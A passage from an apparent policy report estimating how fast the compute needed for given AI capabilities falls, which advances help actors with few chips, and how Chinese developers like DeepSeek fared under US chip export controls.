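Some of the ranges are confidence intervals, while those for the direct method show the spread between capability levels. Ho's interval implies that the limit would last between 1.6 and 9 years for the actor with sixteen H100s.

### Why the figures differ

Scher measures catch-up progress, which is probably faster than progress at the frontier. A developer who is catching up knows that the goal can be reached, often knows roughly how, and can train on the outputs of the model that got there first. The relevant rate depends on how AI is restricted. Export controls against one country leave stronger models in other countries, so the catch-up rate applies. Under a treaty that stops everyone from training above a threshold, developers could still catch up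 with existing models, but the compute needed for a capability that nobody has reached would fall only at the frontier rate.

Estimates also depend on how a study treats post-training. Ho's review cites an estimate that early reasoning models were equivalent to about a tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and math tests. A study of pre-training alone misses this gain, while one that counts the higher scores but not the compute spent on post-training overstates it. Scher believes post-training added less than 10 percent to the compute of most models in his data, but developers publish too little for anyone to check this properly. Reasoning models also use more compute each time someone runs them, which offsets part of the apparent saving in training.

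Progress varies by subject too. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score achievable with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, a curve fitted to earlier models still described later ones well. The curve for math reasoning kept shifting upward. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year in every subject, those four curves should have shifted noticeably too, except where scores were already close to the maximum.

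A regression from MIT also finds slower progress for the field as a whole. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyzed 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025, excluding reasoning models. Unlike the 2024 regression, theirs allows some developers to be more efficient than others. They measured performance on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. At equal compute, models from the last part of the period scored 0.69 higher than those from the first, the same gain as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. The midpoints of those two parts are about 1.6 years apart, so the compute needed for a given score fell roughly 3.5-fold a year.

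Even this moderate figure depends on which developers are included. When Mertens and colleagues restricted the sample to ten major developers, the shared gain fell to about 2.2-fold over the same period and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Differences between developers were much larger. Microsoft's models got about 60 times as much out of their compute as small developers' models did, and DeepSeek's got 2.3 times as much. The direct method follows records set by the most efficient developers, so it will tend to find faster progress than a regression that averages over all developers.

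### Better algorithms or better data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, yet the two models have broadly similar designs. One explanation in Ho's review is that some methods save more compute at larger scale, so the measured gain keeps growing as developers build bigger models, even if nobody invents anything new. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the historical gain to two changes of this type, one of them the switch to the Transformer.

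The other explanation is better data. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages. They now select and rewrite text, pay experts to write more of it, and have strong models generate examples for weaker ones. A regression on parameters, tokens and dates can't separate better learning algorithms from better training data, so its estimate of algorithmic progress includes both.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, tries to separate the components of that progress. Apart from the Transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text, he thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than tenfold, or about 30 percent a year. Engineers also tune software to particular hardware, which can save a lot of compute at first, but the gains soon reach a limit because no chip can run above 100 percent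 of its capacity. He treats methods for handling long documents separately because he can't put a number on them. He thinks better data matters a great deal. Reasoning and learning from human feedback matter too, but he doubts that "efficiency" is the right word for them.

On this basis Byrnes disputes an estimate of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and suspects that it involves some double counting. If a company buys more chips, its network may slow down until engineers find a way to use all of them well. The engineers' improvement is real, but it only makes the larger cluster as efficient as the old one. Anyone who counts both the additional chips and the engineers' work counts the same gain twice.

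Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes suggests the following split:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better data | 8 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
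| Tuning to the hardware and setup | 2.5 |

The cost fell about 1.9-fold a year excluding cheaper hardware, and about 1.4-fold excluding better data as well. The split between these factors is a guess, and Byrnes says he is no expert on training language models. GPT-2 was also tiny by current standards, so the example can't capture gains that appear only at large scale.

Several readers disagreed with Byrnes. One argued that post-training clearly is an efficiency gain, because it lets a small model match a much larger one that lacks it. Another listed about 15 techniques that are used in recent models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot but were not tested in the experiments Byrnes relied on. This reader also pointed to Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, which reached a given score on a common-sense benchmark with about a tenth of the compute that two public model families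 needed in 2023. Byrnes replied that DeepMind had trained Gopher on far more books. Either way, the older model was more efficient, so a model's date is a poor guide to the quality of its methods and data.

Whether a saving comes from data or algorithms matters to a government considering restrictions on publication, though not to an actor with few chips. Byrnes attributes the largest saving in nanochat to a curated collection of educational web pages, which anyone can download. A rule covering only papers about algorithms would not affect that saving.

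Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, complicates the measurements further. Ho's review gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the performance of an earlier model, BERT, for 3 percent of its training compute. Whoever trains the small model saves compute, but someone has to train the large one first. Mertens and colleagues report that the compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold among major developers. That comparison ends with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and retraining it with the original as its teacher. The 50-fold figure leaves out the teacher's compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models known to be distilled from their main estimate. Including them changed the result only from sixfold to fivefold, but developers often don't disclose distillation, so some distilled models probably remained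 in the data.

### The price of using a model

A developer pays to train a model once, but running it takes compute every time. The cost of running a model with a given capability has fallen quickly too. Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in math, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

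The rate in that example, more than 80-fold a year, is much faster than the average. Rates depend a great deal on the test and the score. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone.

These prices reflect cheaper chips and competition, which can force companies to accept lower profits, as well as better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove the first two influences in *The Price of Progress* (2025). They found that the price of a given performance fell five- to tenfold a year. When they looked only at open-weight models, to control for competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, the remaining fall was about threefold a year. A later paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), finds that the hardware-adjusted rate for using models is close to the historical rate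 for pre-training. The agreement may be partly a coincidence. Byrnes thinks the cost of using models has fallen mostly because of distillation, in which small models learn from improving large ones.

An actor who downloads an open-weight model needs compute only to run it. If the actor's budget is fixed, the 13-fold figure applies, because cheaper chips and lower profit margins also help. If export controls fix the number of chips, a figure closer to threefold is more appropriate. Sixteen H100s could then produce about three times as many answers of the same quality after one year, and 27 times as many after three years.

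### Published work and dangerous capabilities

None of these studies measures how much of the progress came from publication. Mertens and colleagues come closest, finding that progress shared across the field and advantages specific to one developer contributed about equally to the 50-fold fall. But methods can become common without being published, and a developer can keep an advantage after publishing its methods. DeepSeek, for example, describes many of its methods in detail, but another company may lack the data or skill to copy them.

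If publication accounted for half of a tenfold annual gain on a logarithmic scale, then without it the compute requirement would fall about 3.2-fold a year (the square root of ten), and the limit in the worked case would last 5.4 years instead of 2.7. If publication's share were a tenth, the limit would last only about four months longer. The case for restricting publication therefore depends on the size of this share, which nobody has estimated.

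Models with equal benchmark scores also may not be equally dangerous. Developers can train a model to do well on a popular test without improving it much otherwise. Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for this by comparing models' results on benchmarks that developers advertise with their results on benchmarks that developers ignore. Models did slightly better on the advertised ones, by an amount equal to two or three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. That is reassuring about benchmarks in general, but it doesn't show that a small model with a good score on biology questions could guide someone through weeks of failed experiments. If small models match large ones on exams before they match them on long practical tasks, the estimates exaggerate how fast the compute needed for the most worrying capabilities is falling.

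The error could also go the other way. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with a math benchmark, the shared gain rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold. The gap between a major developer's models at the 90th and 10th percentiles of efficiency grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. The researchers suspect that some developers deliberately focused on math. A group that wanted only one dangerous capability could focus its data and training in the same way, and might need much less compute than an average over many benchmarks suggests.

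## Which advances help actors with few chips

The rates in the previous section are averages over many methods and over models of very different sizes. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether the compute requirement falls as fast at 10²¹ FLOP as at 10²⁵, so they assumed that it does. If it doesn't, the rate may differ between an actor with sixteen chips and a company with 100,000. Researchers have tried to check this by testing individual methods at several scales.

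### Removing one method at a time

An ablation removes or reverts one part of a working system and measures how much worse the system gets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which first appeared in November 2025, a team at MIT ran ablations on a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. For each variant, they retuned the learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the parameters) and recorded how much compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach. Dividing the variant's compute by the modern design's gives the efficiency gain from the missing part.

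Most gains were small. A newer activation function, the formula that each unit of the network applies to its input, gave a gain of 1.17. Rotary position encoding, which gives the network each token's position in the text, gave 1.44. Schedules for lowering the learning rate during training differed by less than 5 percent. The biggest gains came from the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into parameter changes (1.67), and from moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range (1.87).

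The gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes since 2017 predicts a 3.55-fold combined gain, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T. Once the rest of a design has been fitted around a part, removing that part hurts performance more than adding it originally helped. Anyone who multiplies the gains reported in separate papers will therefore overestimate how fast those papers weaken a limit on compute.

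### Gains that grow with scale

Improvements of this size can't add up to the 22,000-fold gain that the historical regression implies. The MIT team therefore tested whether some methods save more compute in larger models. They trained the modern Transformer, a version of it with the four older parts, and an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one token at a time and was the standard language network before 2017. The networks ranged from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters.

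Above a floor that no model can get below, loss falls roughly as a power of compute. If the old method's loss falls as C^(−a) and the new method's as C^(−b), the efficiency gain is proportional to

C^(1 − a/b)

where C is the compute that the old method needs. With equal exponents, the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, the gain keeps growing.

The two Transformers had nearly equal exponents, so the newer parts help about as much in a larger model as in a smaller one. The LSTM's exponent was clearly worse, and it needed 8 times as much compute as the Transformer at a high loss and 29 times as much at a lower loss. Extending the fitted lines gives a gain over the LSTM of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, and about 350-fold at 2023 levels even for an early type of Transformer.

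The switch to the Transformer was therefore a scale-dependent advance. The team identifies one more, the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and amount of training text, known as Chinchilla scaling. An earlier rule allotted too much of any extra compute to bigger models and too little to more text. Following it wasted little compute in small models and more in large ones. By 2023 the correction gave an efficiency gain of about 3.7-fold, assuming developers had followed the old rule, which is unclear for many models.

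A 2026 revision of the paper estimates the total gain by 2023 at 3,360-fold, down from 6,930-fold in the first version. The two scale-dependent advances make up 88 percent of the revised total on a logarithmic scale. That total is extrapolated from tiny networks over many orders of magnitude. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap between the two.

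The paper may also understate how much gains depend on scale, because it treats mixture of experts as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought cites two other studies, one estimating a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

### What a small cluster gets

Forethought uses figures from the first version of the MIT paper to compare efficiency gains with and without growing compute. Between 2017 and 2025, the compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year. Algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient for a developer that kept pace with that growth, a gain of 3.5-fold a year. For a developer whose training runs stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain was only about 155-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

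Most of the 155-fold gain came from a single advance, the Transformer. Interpolating between Forethought's figures gives a gain of about 60-fold from the Transformer at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which leaves roughly 2.6-fold over eight years for all the other pre-training methods in the calculation.

But even a small modern cluster can train models with far more than 10¹⁸ FLOP. The sixteen H100s in the worked case can perform 10¹⁸ FLOP in under three minutes. In three and a half weeks they could perform 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the figure the first version of the MIT paper uses for the leading models of 2023. So such a cluster already gets most of the benefit of the scale-dependent advances found so far.

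The effect of publishing the next advance depends on what the controls are meant to achieve. Suppose someone publishes a method whose advantage grows as the Transformer's did, by a factor of about 2.2 for every tenfold increase in compute. A leader with ten times a follower's chips would get 2.2 times the follower's gain, so its lead would grow from 10 to 1 to about 22 to 1, measured in compute under the old method. Publishing the method would therefore help if the aim is to preserve a relative lead.

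An advance that saves almost no compute on small models can still make an absolute limit on capability harder to enforce. For a given capability, the relevant efficiency gain is the one at that level of capability, whoever trains the model. If a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and a new method is 1,000 times more efficient at that level, the capability will take 10²³ FLOP, which sixteen H100s can supply in six months.

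Forethought argues that a hard cap on training runs would be more effective than earlier estimates implied, because those estimates counted the effect of growing compute as a steady flow of new methods. This argument holds between major discoveries. The revised MIT figures, excluding the Transformer, show a gain of less than tenfold between 2017 and 2023, or about 1.5-fold a year. At that pace the limit in the worked case would last about 16 years, but a single discovery as important as the Transformer could end it almost at once.

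### Where the rest of the progress comes from

A rate of 1.5-fold a year is far below the 10- or 16-fold that studies of recent models find. If these estimates are roughly right, most catch-up progress must come from something other than network design, such as post-training, distillation or better data.

An experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* supports the last of these. It separates the effect of improving the model from the effect of improving the training text. The model design changes from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, a recent open model. The training text changes from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit, to collections such as UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to predict which text will improve a model. Data contributed more, although the article calls it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less.

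Better data may especially help small actors. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training text improved models trained with little compute but made the largest runs worse. If that holds generally, data filtering is the reverse of a scale-dependent advance, because it helps less as compute grows.

### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted seven well-known methods by whether they need scale. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute. A compute-dependent (roughly, scale-dependent) advance helps a great deal at high compute but has little effect or even does harm at low compute.

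Estimates based on results in the original papers put the efficiency gain at 20- to 50-fold for the Transformer, 7- to 11-fold for the mixture of experts, and about 5- to 7-fold for sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens. All three are classed as compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods, which include rotary position encoding and layer normalization, have gains of 1.7-fold or less.

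They then trained a copy of GPT-2 at two sizes for 50,000 steps, adding one method at a time, and counted how many steps each version needed to match the plain model's final loss. A figure below 1 means the method wasted compute.

| Method | Class | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
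| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The three independent methods together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues take these results as support for their classification, but the evidence is weak for the compute-dependent methods. These methods stopped doing harm in the larger model but did not yet help, and that model is only about twice the size of the smaller one. The researchers lacked the resources to train larger models, did not test the mixture of experts, and stopped training long before the models had finished improving.

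The compute-independent methods also helped the larger model less. If their gains really shrink with model size, these methods benefit small developers more than large ones, but the difference may be an artifact of stopping both models after the same number of steps. The MIT team compared old and new Transformers over a wider range of sizes and found an almost constant gain.

Measuring progress in FLOP misses most of the benefit of FlashAttention, which reduces the time a chip spends moving data in and out of memory but barely changes the number of operations. By the usual definition, its efficiency gain is a factor of about 1, or almost no improvement, yet it cut the training time of the larger model from 484 minutes to 320. A developer with a fixed number of chips can therefore do about 50% more training in the same time, but FlashAttention doesn't help a developer do more training under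 a legal threshold written in FLOP.

The most effective methods in DeepSeek-V3 were compute-dependent, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. DeepSeek could benefit from them because it still had a large cluster despite export controls. The final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would take sixteen chips about 20 years. A method that greatly helps a state under export controls may therefore help a small group much less.

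### The cost of discovering a method

An actor with few chips can use a published method, but has to run experiments to discover an unpublished one. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett cataloged 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Where the original paper gave enough detail, he estimated the total compute used in an innovation's experiments and the speed of the hardware.

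Some famous results took little compute. The table gives a few of his estimates and the time sixteen H100s would need to repeat the experiments, again at 40 percent of peak speed.

| Innovation | What it does | FLOP in the original paper | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Lets the network process all tokens at once | 4 × 10¹⁹ | Under 2 hours |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Reduces time spent moving data | 6 × 10²⁰ | 27 hours |
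| Chinchilla scaling (2022) | Balances model size and training text | 1 × 10²³ | 6 months |
| Multi-head latent attention (2024) | Saves memory when the model runs | 1.6 × 10²³ | 9 months |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains the model to predict several tokens ahead | 3.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 years |

Capping an actor's total operations at GPT-2's training compute, on the order of 10²¹ FLOP, would still have allowed about half of the 36 innovations, as would capping its hardware at eight H100s. Barnett therefore doubts that caps alone would slow research much. He also thinks US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states, which have more than enough chips for such experiments.

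The hardware cap rules out even less for a small actor than the count suggests. Most of the innovations that used more than eight H100s are ways of spreading a training run over many chips, which an actor confined to eight chips would seldom need. Nine of the 36 innovations took hardly any computation to develop. Several of these compute exactly the same result more efficiently, so a few steps on a large cluster are enough to test them.

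The caps would become more restrictive over time. Among innovations that took substantial compute to develop, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median such innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, which sixteen H100s would need five years to perform. But part of the growth may reflect how much compute researchers had. With less, they might have run smaller experiments, abandoned bad ideas sooner, and looked for methods that suit small models.

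Barnett's method also leaves out a lot of the compute needed to develop an advance. Papers rarely report the failed experiments that came before the successful ones. He counts only the paper that introduced a method, not the later, often much larger experiments that showed it was worth using in a big model. The Transformer's inventors needed less than two hours' worth of computation on the sixteen H100s, but an actor looking for a comparable advance would have to test many other designs too.

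### If research depends on compute

The model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* gives experiments a much larger role. It borrows an equation from the economics of growth:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the best algorithms, E is the compute available for experiments, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. The growth rate of A eventually settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If compute for experiments stops growing, algorithmic progress continues for a time but keeps slowing.

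A variant of the model includes researchers as well as compute. With estimates for OpenAI, labor has about two thirds of the weight and compute one third, and λ/β is 0.95. If compute for experiments stopped growing while the research staff kept growing 60 percent a year, as OpenAI's has, algorithms would improve about 1.35-fold a year. AI systems that do research would count as additional labor and could raise that rate.

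The paper tests two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and finds that the length of the tasks a model can complete rises steadily with training compute. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but it does not settle whether research needs compute. The link between experiments and discoveries remains an assumption, and it is hard to test against the historical record because experimental compute and algorithms have improved together.

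Barnett's count is consistent with this model, since a cap that permits most individual experiments can still reduce how many researchers can run in total. How much that slows research depends on how many experiments fail for each one that succeeds, which neither paper measures.

### Recognizing a good method

Scale dependence is another reason research needs compute. In a small experiment, a scale-dependent method may look no better than a carefully tuned older one, or worse, as sparse attention did at 50 million parameters. A researcher with few chips could therefore invent such a method and discard it. At large scale, its advantage is obvious. In Forethought's example, if nobody had discovered the Transformer before 2026, even a badly built one tried that year might be 100 times better than an LSTM, rather than the 1,000 times better a well-built one would be, and researchers would notice.

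A worldwide cap on training would therefore prevent people from learning how well some of the most valuable methods work, even if they had already thought of them. If the largest training runs keep growing, Forethought expects attempts to hold back algorithmic progress to be less effective, because each increase in scale makes it easier to see which methods work and may make new ones worthwhile. It does not think past rates of progress reliably predict the rate at those larger scales, since nobody knows how many good methods become available at 10³² FLOP.

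Export controls on one country don't stop companies elsewhere from running large experiments. When a company with a big cluster publishes its results, readers with small clusters learn which ideas are worth pursuing without having to test them. Repeating the Chinchilla experiments would occupy sixteen H100s for six months, but a reader can apply their conclusion without repeating them. Publication probably helps a small actor more with results like these than with ideas it could have tested itself in an afternoon.

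### Reinforcement learning

All of these experiments concern pre-training. The MIT paper covers the period up to 2023, before reasoning models. Sanderson and colleagues leave out reinforcement learning, as does Barnett. Yet much of the recent improvement comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In this method, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones.

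Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning probably depend on scale too. The method strengthens a model's successful attempts, so it has nothing to strengthen when a model never solves a problem. Several studies have also found that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. But no study has measured how the efficiency gain changes with compute. This would be hard to measure because reinforcement learning follows several other training stages that also affect the result. Its main benefit may also be on tasks unlike those in the training set, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that.

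Better reinforcement learning methods may take less compute to discover than better pre-training methods. Barnett noted that post-training used much less compute than pre-training when he wrote, but warned that this might change as developers spent more on post-training.

Even if reinforcement learning works only on capable models, an actor with few chips does not have to train one from scratch. It can download an open-weight model that already solves some of the problems and continue training from there. The actor then needs compute only to generate attempts at the problems and update the model, because another developer has already done the large-scale training that the method depends on.

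## What happened when chip controls met open research

Since October 2022, Chinese AI developers have had restricted access to chips and unrestricted access to published research. Their record shows how the two policies work together in practice, but the evidence is only observational. No country with similar engineers and the same chip controls lacks access to the papers, so China's record can't be compared with one. The best-documented part is a pair of models from DeepSeek, a company that grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer.

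### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and described its training in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. The cluster had 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia designed for China after the first US controls. An H800 computes about as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The US government stopped H800 sales to China in October 2023.

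The training took 2.788 million chip-hours. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour and calculated a total of $5.576 million, which many people took for the cost of developing the model. As DeepSeek states, the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries. But anyone who follows the published method can skip much of that earlier work, so $5.6 million is closer to the real cost for a reader of the report than it was for DeepSeek.

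DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company made it by applying reinforcement learning to the base version of V3. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. Simple programs scored them, for example by comparing a final number with the correct one or by running code against tests. Training then made the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average. An early version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students.

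The reinforcement learning ran on 512 H800s. This and the preparation of some training data took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5 percent of what V3 had needed, at an estimated cost of $294,000. That sum excludes V3 itself and trials on a smaller model, for which DeepSeek used A100s, an older Nvidia chip that the 2022 controls already covered. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, compared with 79.2 for OpenAI's o1, and 71.5 percent on a test of PhD-level science, compared with 75.7 for o1. Egan (2025) points out in *Global Compute and National Security* that R1 came out a little over four months after o1.

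### Borrowed methods and new ones

DeepSeek built both models largely on published research, some of it its own.

| Method | What it does | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Uses only part of the network for each token | Google and others; DeepSeek published a version with smaller experts in 2024 |
| Multi-head latent attention | Compresses the stored information about earlier tokens | DeepSeek, published with V2 in 2024 |
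| Multi-token prediction | Trains the model to predict further ahead | Adapted from another group's 2024 paper |
| 8-bit training | Does most of the arithmetic with shorter numbers | Earlier papers; DeepSeek was the first to report it working on a very large model |
| Load balancing without a penalty | Keeps all the experts busy | DeepSeek, first used at this scale in V3 |
| DualPipe | Lets chips compute while they exchange data | DeepSeek, new in V3, building on published scheduling methods |
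| Group relative policy optimization | Scores each answer against others to the same question | DeepSeek, published in 2024 as a simpler form of a 2017 OpenAI method |

In every mixture of experts, the router tends to favor some experts, which leaves the chips that hold the others idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the quantity that training minimizes, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek's load-balancing method instead gives each expert an adjustable number, which the router adds to the expert's score when it chooses where to send a token. After each training step, the number falls slightly for overloaded experts and rises slightly for underloaded ones.

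DualPipe reduces the time chips spend waiting for data. V3's experts are spread across many servers, and without DualPipe the chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as computing. DualPipe runs two streams of work at once, so a chip can compute for one while data for the other is in transit. DeepSeek also sent each token to no more than four servers, which reduced traffic on the slowest connections.

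Eight-bit arithmetic is in theory twice as fast as the usual 16-bit arithmetic, but it can't accurately represent both very large and very small values at once. DeepSeek divided the numbers into small groups, rescaled each group separately, and added up the results at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss from 16-bit training.

DeepSeek published all of these methods, along with the weights of both models.

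### Did scarcity cause the efficiency?

One view is that the controls backfired. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes them as a selection pressure that forced Chinese developers to become efficient. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) argues more moderately that the controls raised costs and uncertainty, and that developers adapted with chips that met the rules, models that needed less compute, and better software. DeepSeek's reports show that it could start from methods other groups had published.

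The H800 gives this view some support, because its weakness was slow communication between chips and much of the engineering in V3 hides or reduces communication time. Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, also links its efficiency to scarcity. According to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the company says it raised computing efficiency by 250 percent "despite constrained hardware resources" when it developed Kimi K3, its largest model. The article doesn't give the baseline for that figure.

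It is much harder to show that these developers would have been less efficient with more chips. Efficiency saves money for everyone, and 8-bit arithmetic speeds up an H100 as much as an H800. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies, in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But these were chip companies, which may have had to spend more on research just to replace what they could no longer buy.

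Low running costs are also weaker evidence than they seem. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* cites a RAND estimate that Chinese models cost between a sixth and a tenth as much to run as comparable American ones, and attributes this directly to hardware constraints. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a much smaller difference when it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, which it chose as the most cost-competitive American model of similar capability. The Chinese model cost between 53 percent less and 41 percent more, depending on the benchmark.

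Egan, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, takes the opposite view. She considers DeepSeek's results consistent with the fall in compute requirements that researchers had already measured, and points out that it is cheaper to follow another developer than to go first. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to estimate that training a model of V3's size would take about 2.5 million chip-hours, which is close enough to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported to make that figure believable. But the formulas take the size of the model and the amount of training text as given, so they can't show whether V3 is unusually capable for the compute it used.

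Whether V3 was ahead of the trend depends on the model chosen for comparison. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B came out five months earlier and took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, almost twelve times as much as V3, yet V3 did better in DeepSeek's tests. Even if the compute needed for a given level of performance fell tenfold a year, five months would explain only a factor of 2.6. The Llama model's inefficiency probably explains part of the remaining difference.

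Egan also argues that compute still limits Chinese developers, even if they can match an existing model cheaply. They need chips to run experiments, serve customers, and train models more capable than any that exist. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." He has an interest in saying so because he wants to buy more chips, just as Moonshot has an interest in advertising what its engineers achieved without them.

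Both views can be partly right. A shortage of chips may have pushed DeepSeek to work harder on communication between chips while also preventing it from training a larger model. An official who wants to preserve a relative lead would need to compare what Chinese developers built with what they would have built if they had been free to buy any chip. V3's success isn't enough to determine that difference.

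### The gap in 2026

Estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones depend heavily on which tests are used. DeepSeek's results put V4 Pro, released in April 2026, about level with American models that were two months old. CAISI put it about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included some that are not public. V4 Pro scored 97 percent on competition math problems, close to the 100 percent scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of translating programs into other programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Developers can't tailor their training to a test they have never seen, so CAISI's estimate is probably the better guide to general ability.

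Public indexes show a smaller gap. *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that in the same month, the best open-weight models scored 54 on the company's index and GPT-5.5 scored 60. *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) reports that in June, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 became the first Chinese model to rank among the top three worldwide on a major benchmark.

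Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and it beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of tests on designing web pages and other user interfaces. The release prompted the headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). However, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes, found K3 well below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks such as writing exploits.

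The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported the British institute's estimate that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. That figure can't be converted into months, and China Daily is a state-run newspaper. But in late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (2026) reported that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

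The United States still has a relative lead of four to nine months, though the British figures suggest it has shrunk. The controls have done much less to limit Chinese capabilities in absolute terms. Chinese developers reached the general level of GPT-5 within about eight months and then made models of that level free to download. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

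Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads in the past year on Hugging Face, the main American site for sharing models, according to Xinhua. Downloads don't show which companies use a model or how much, but some American companies say they use Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer service relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models.

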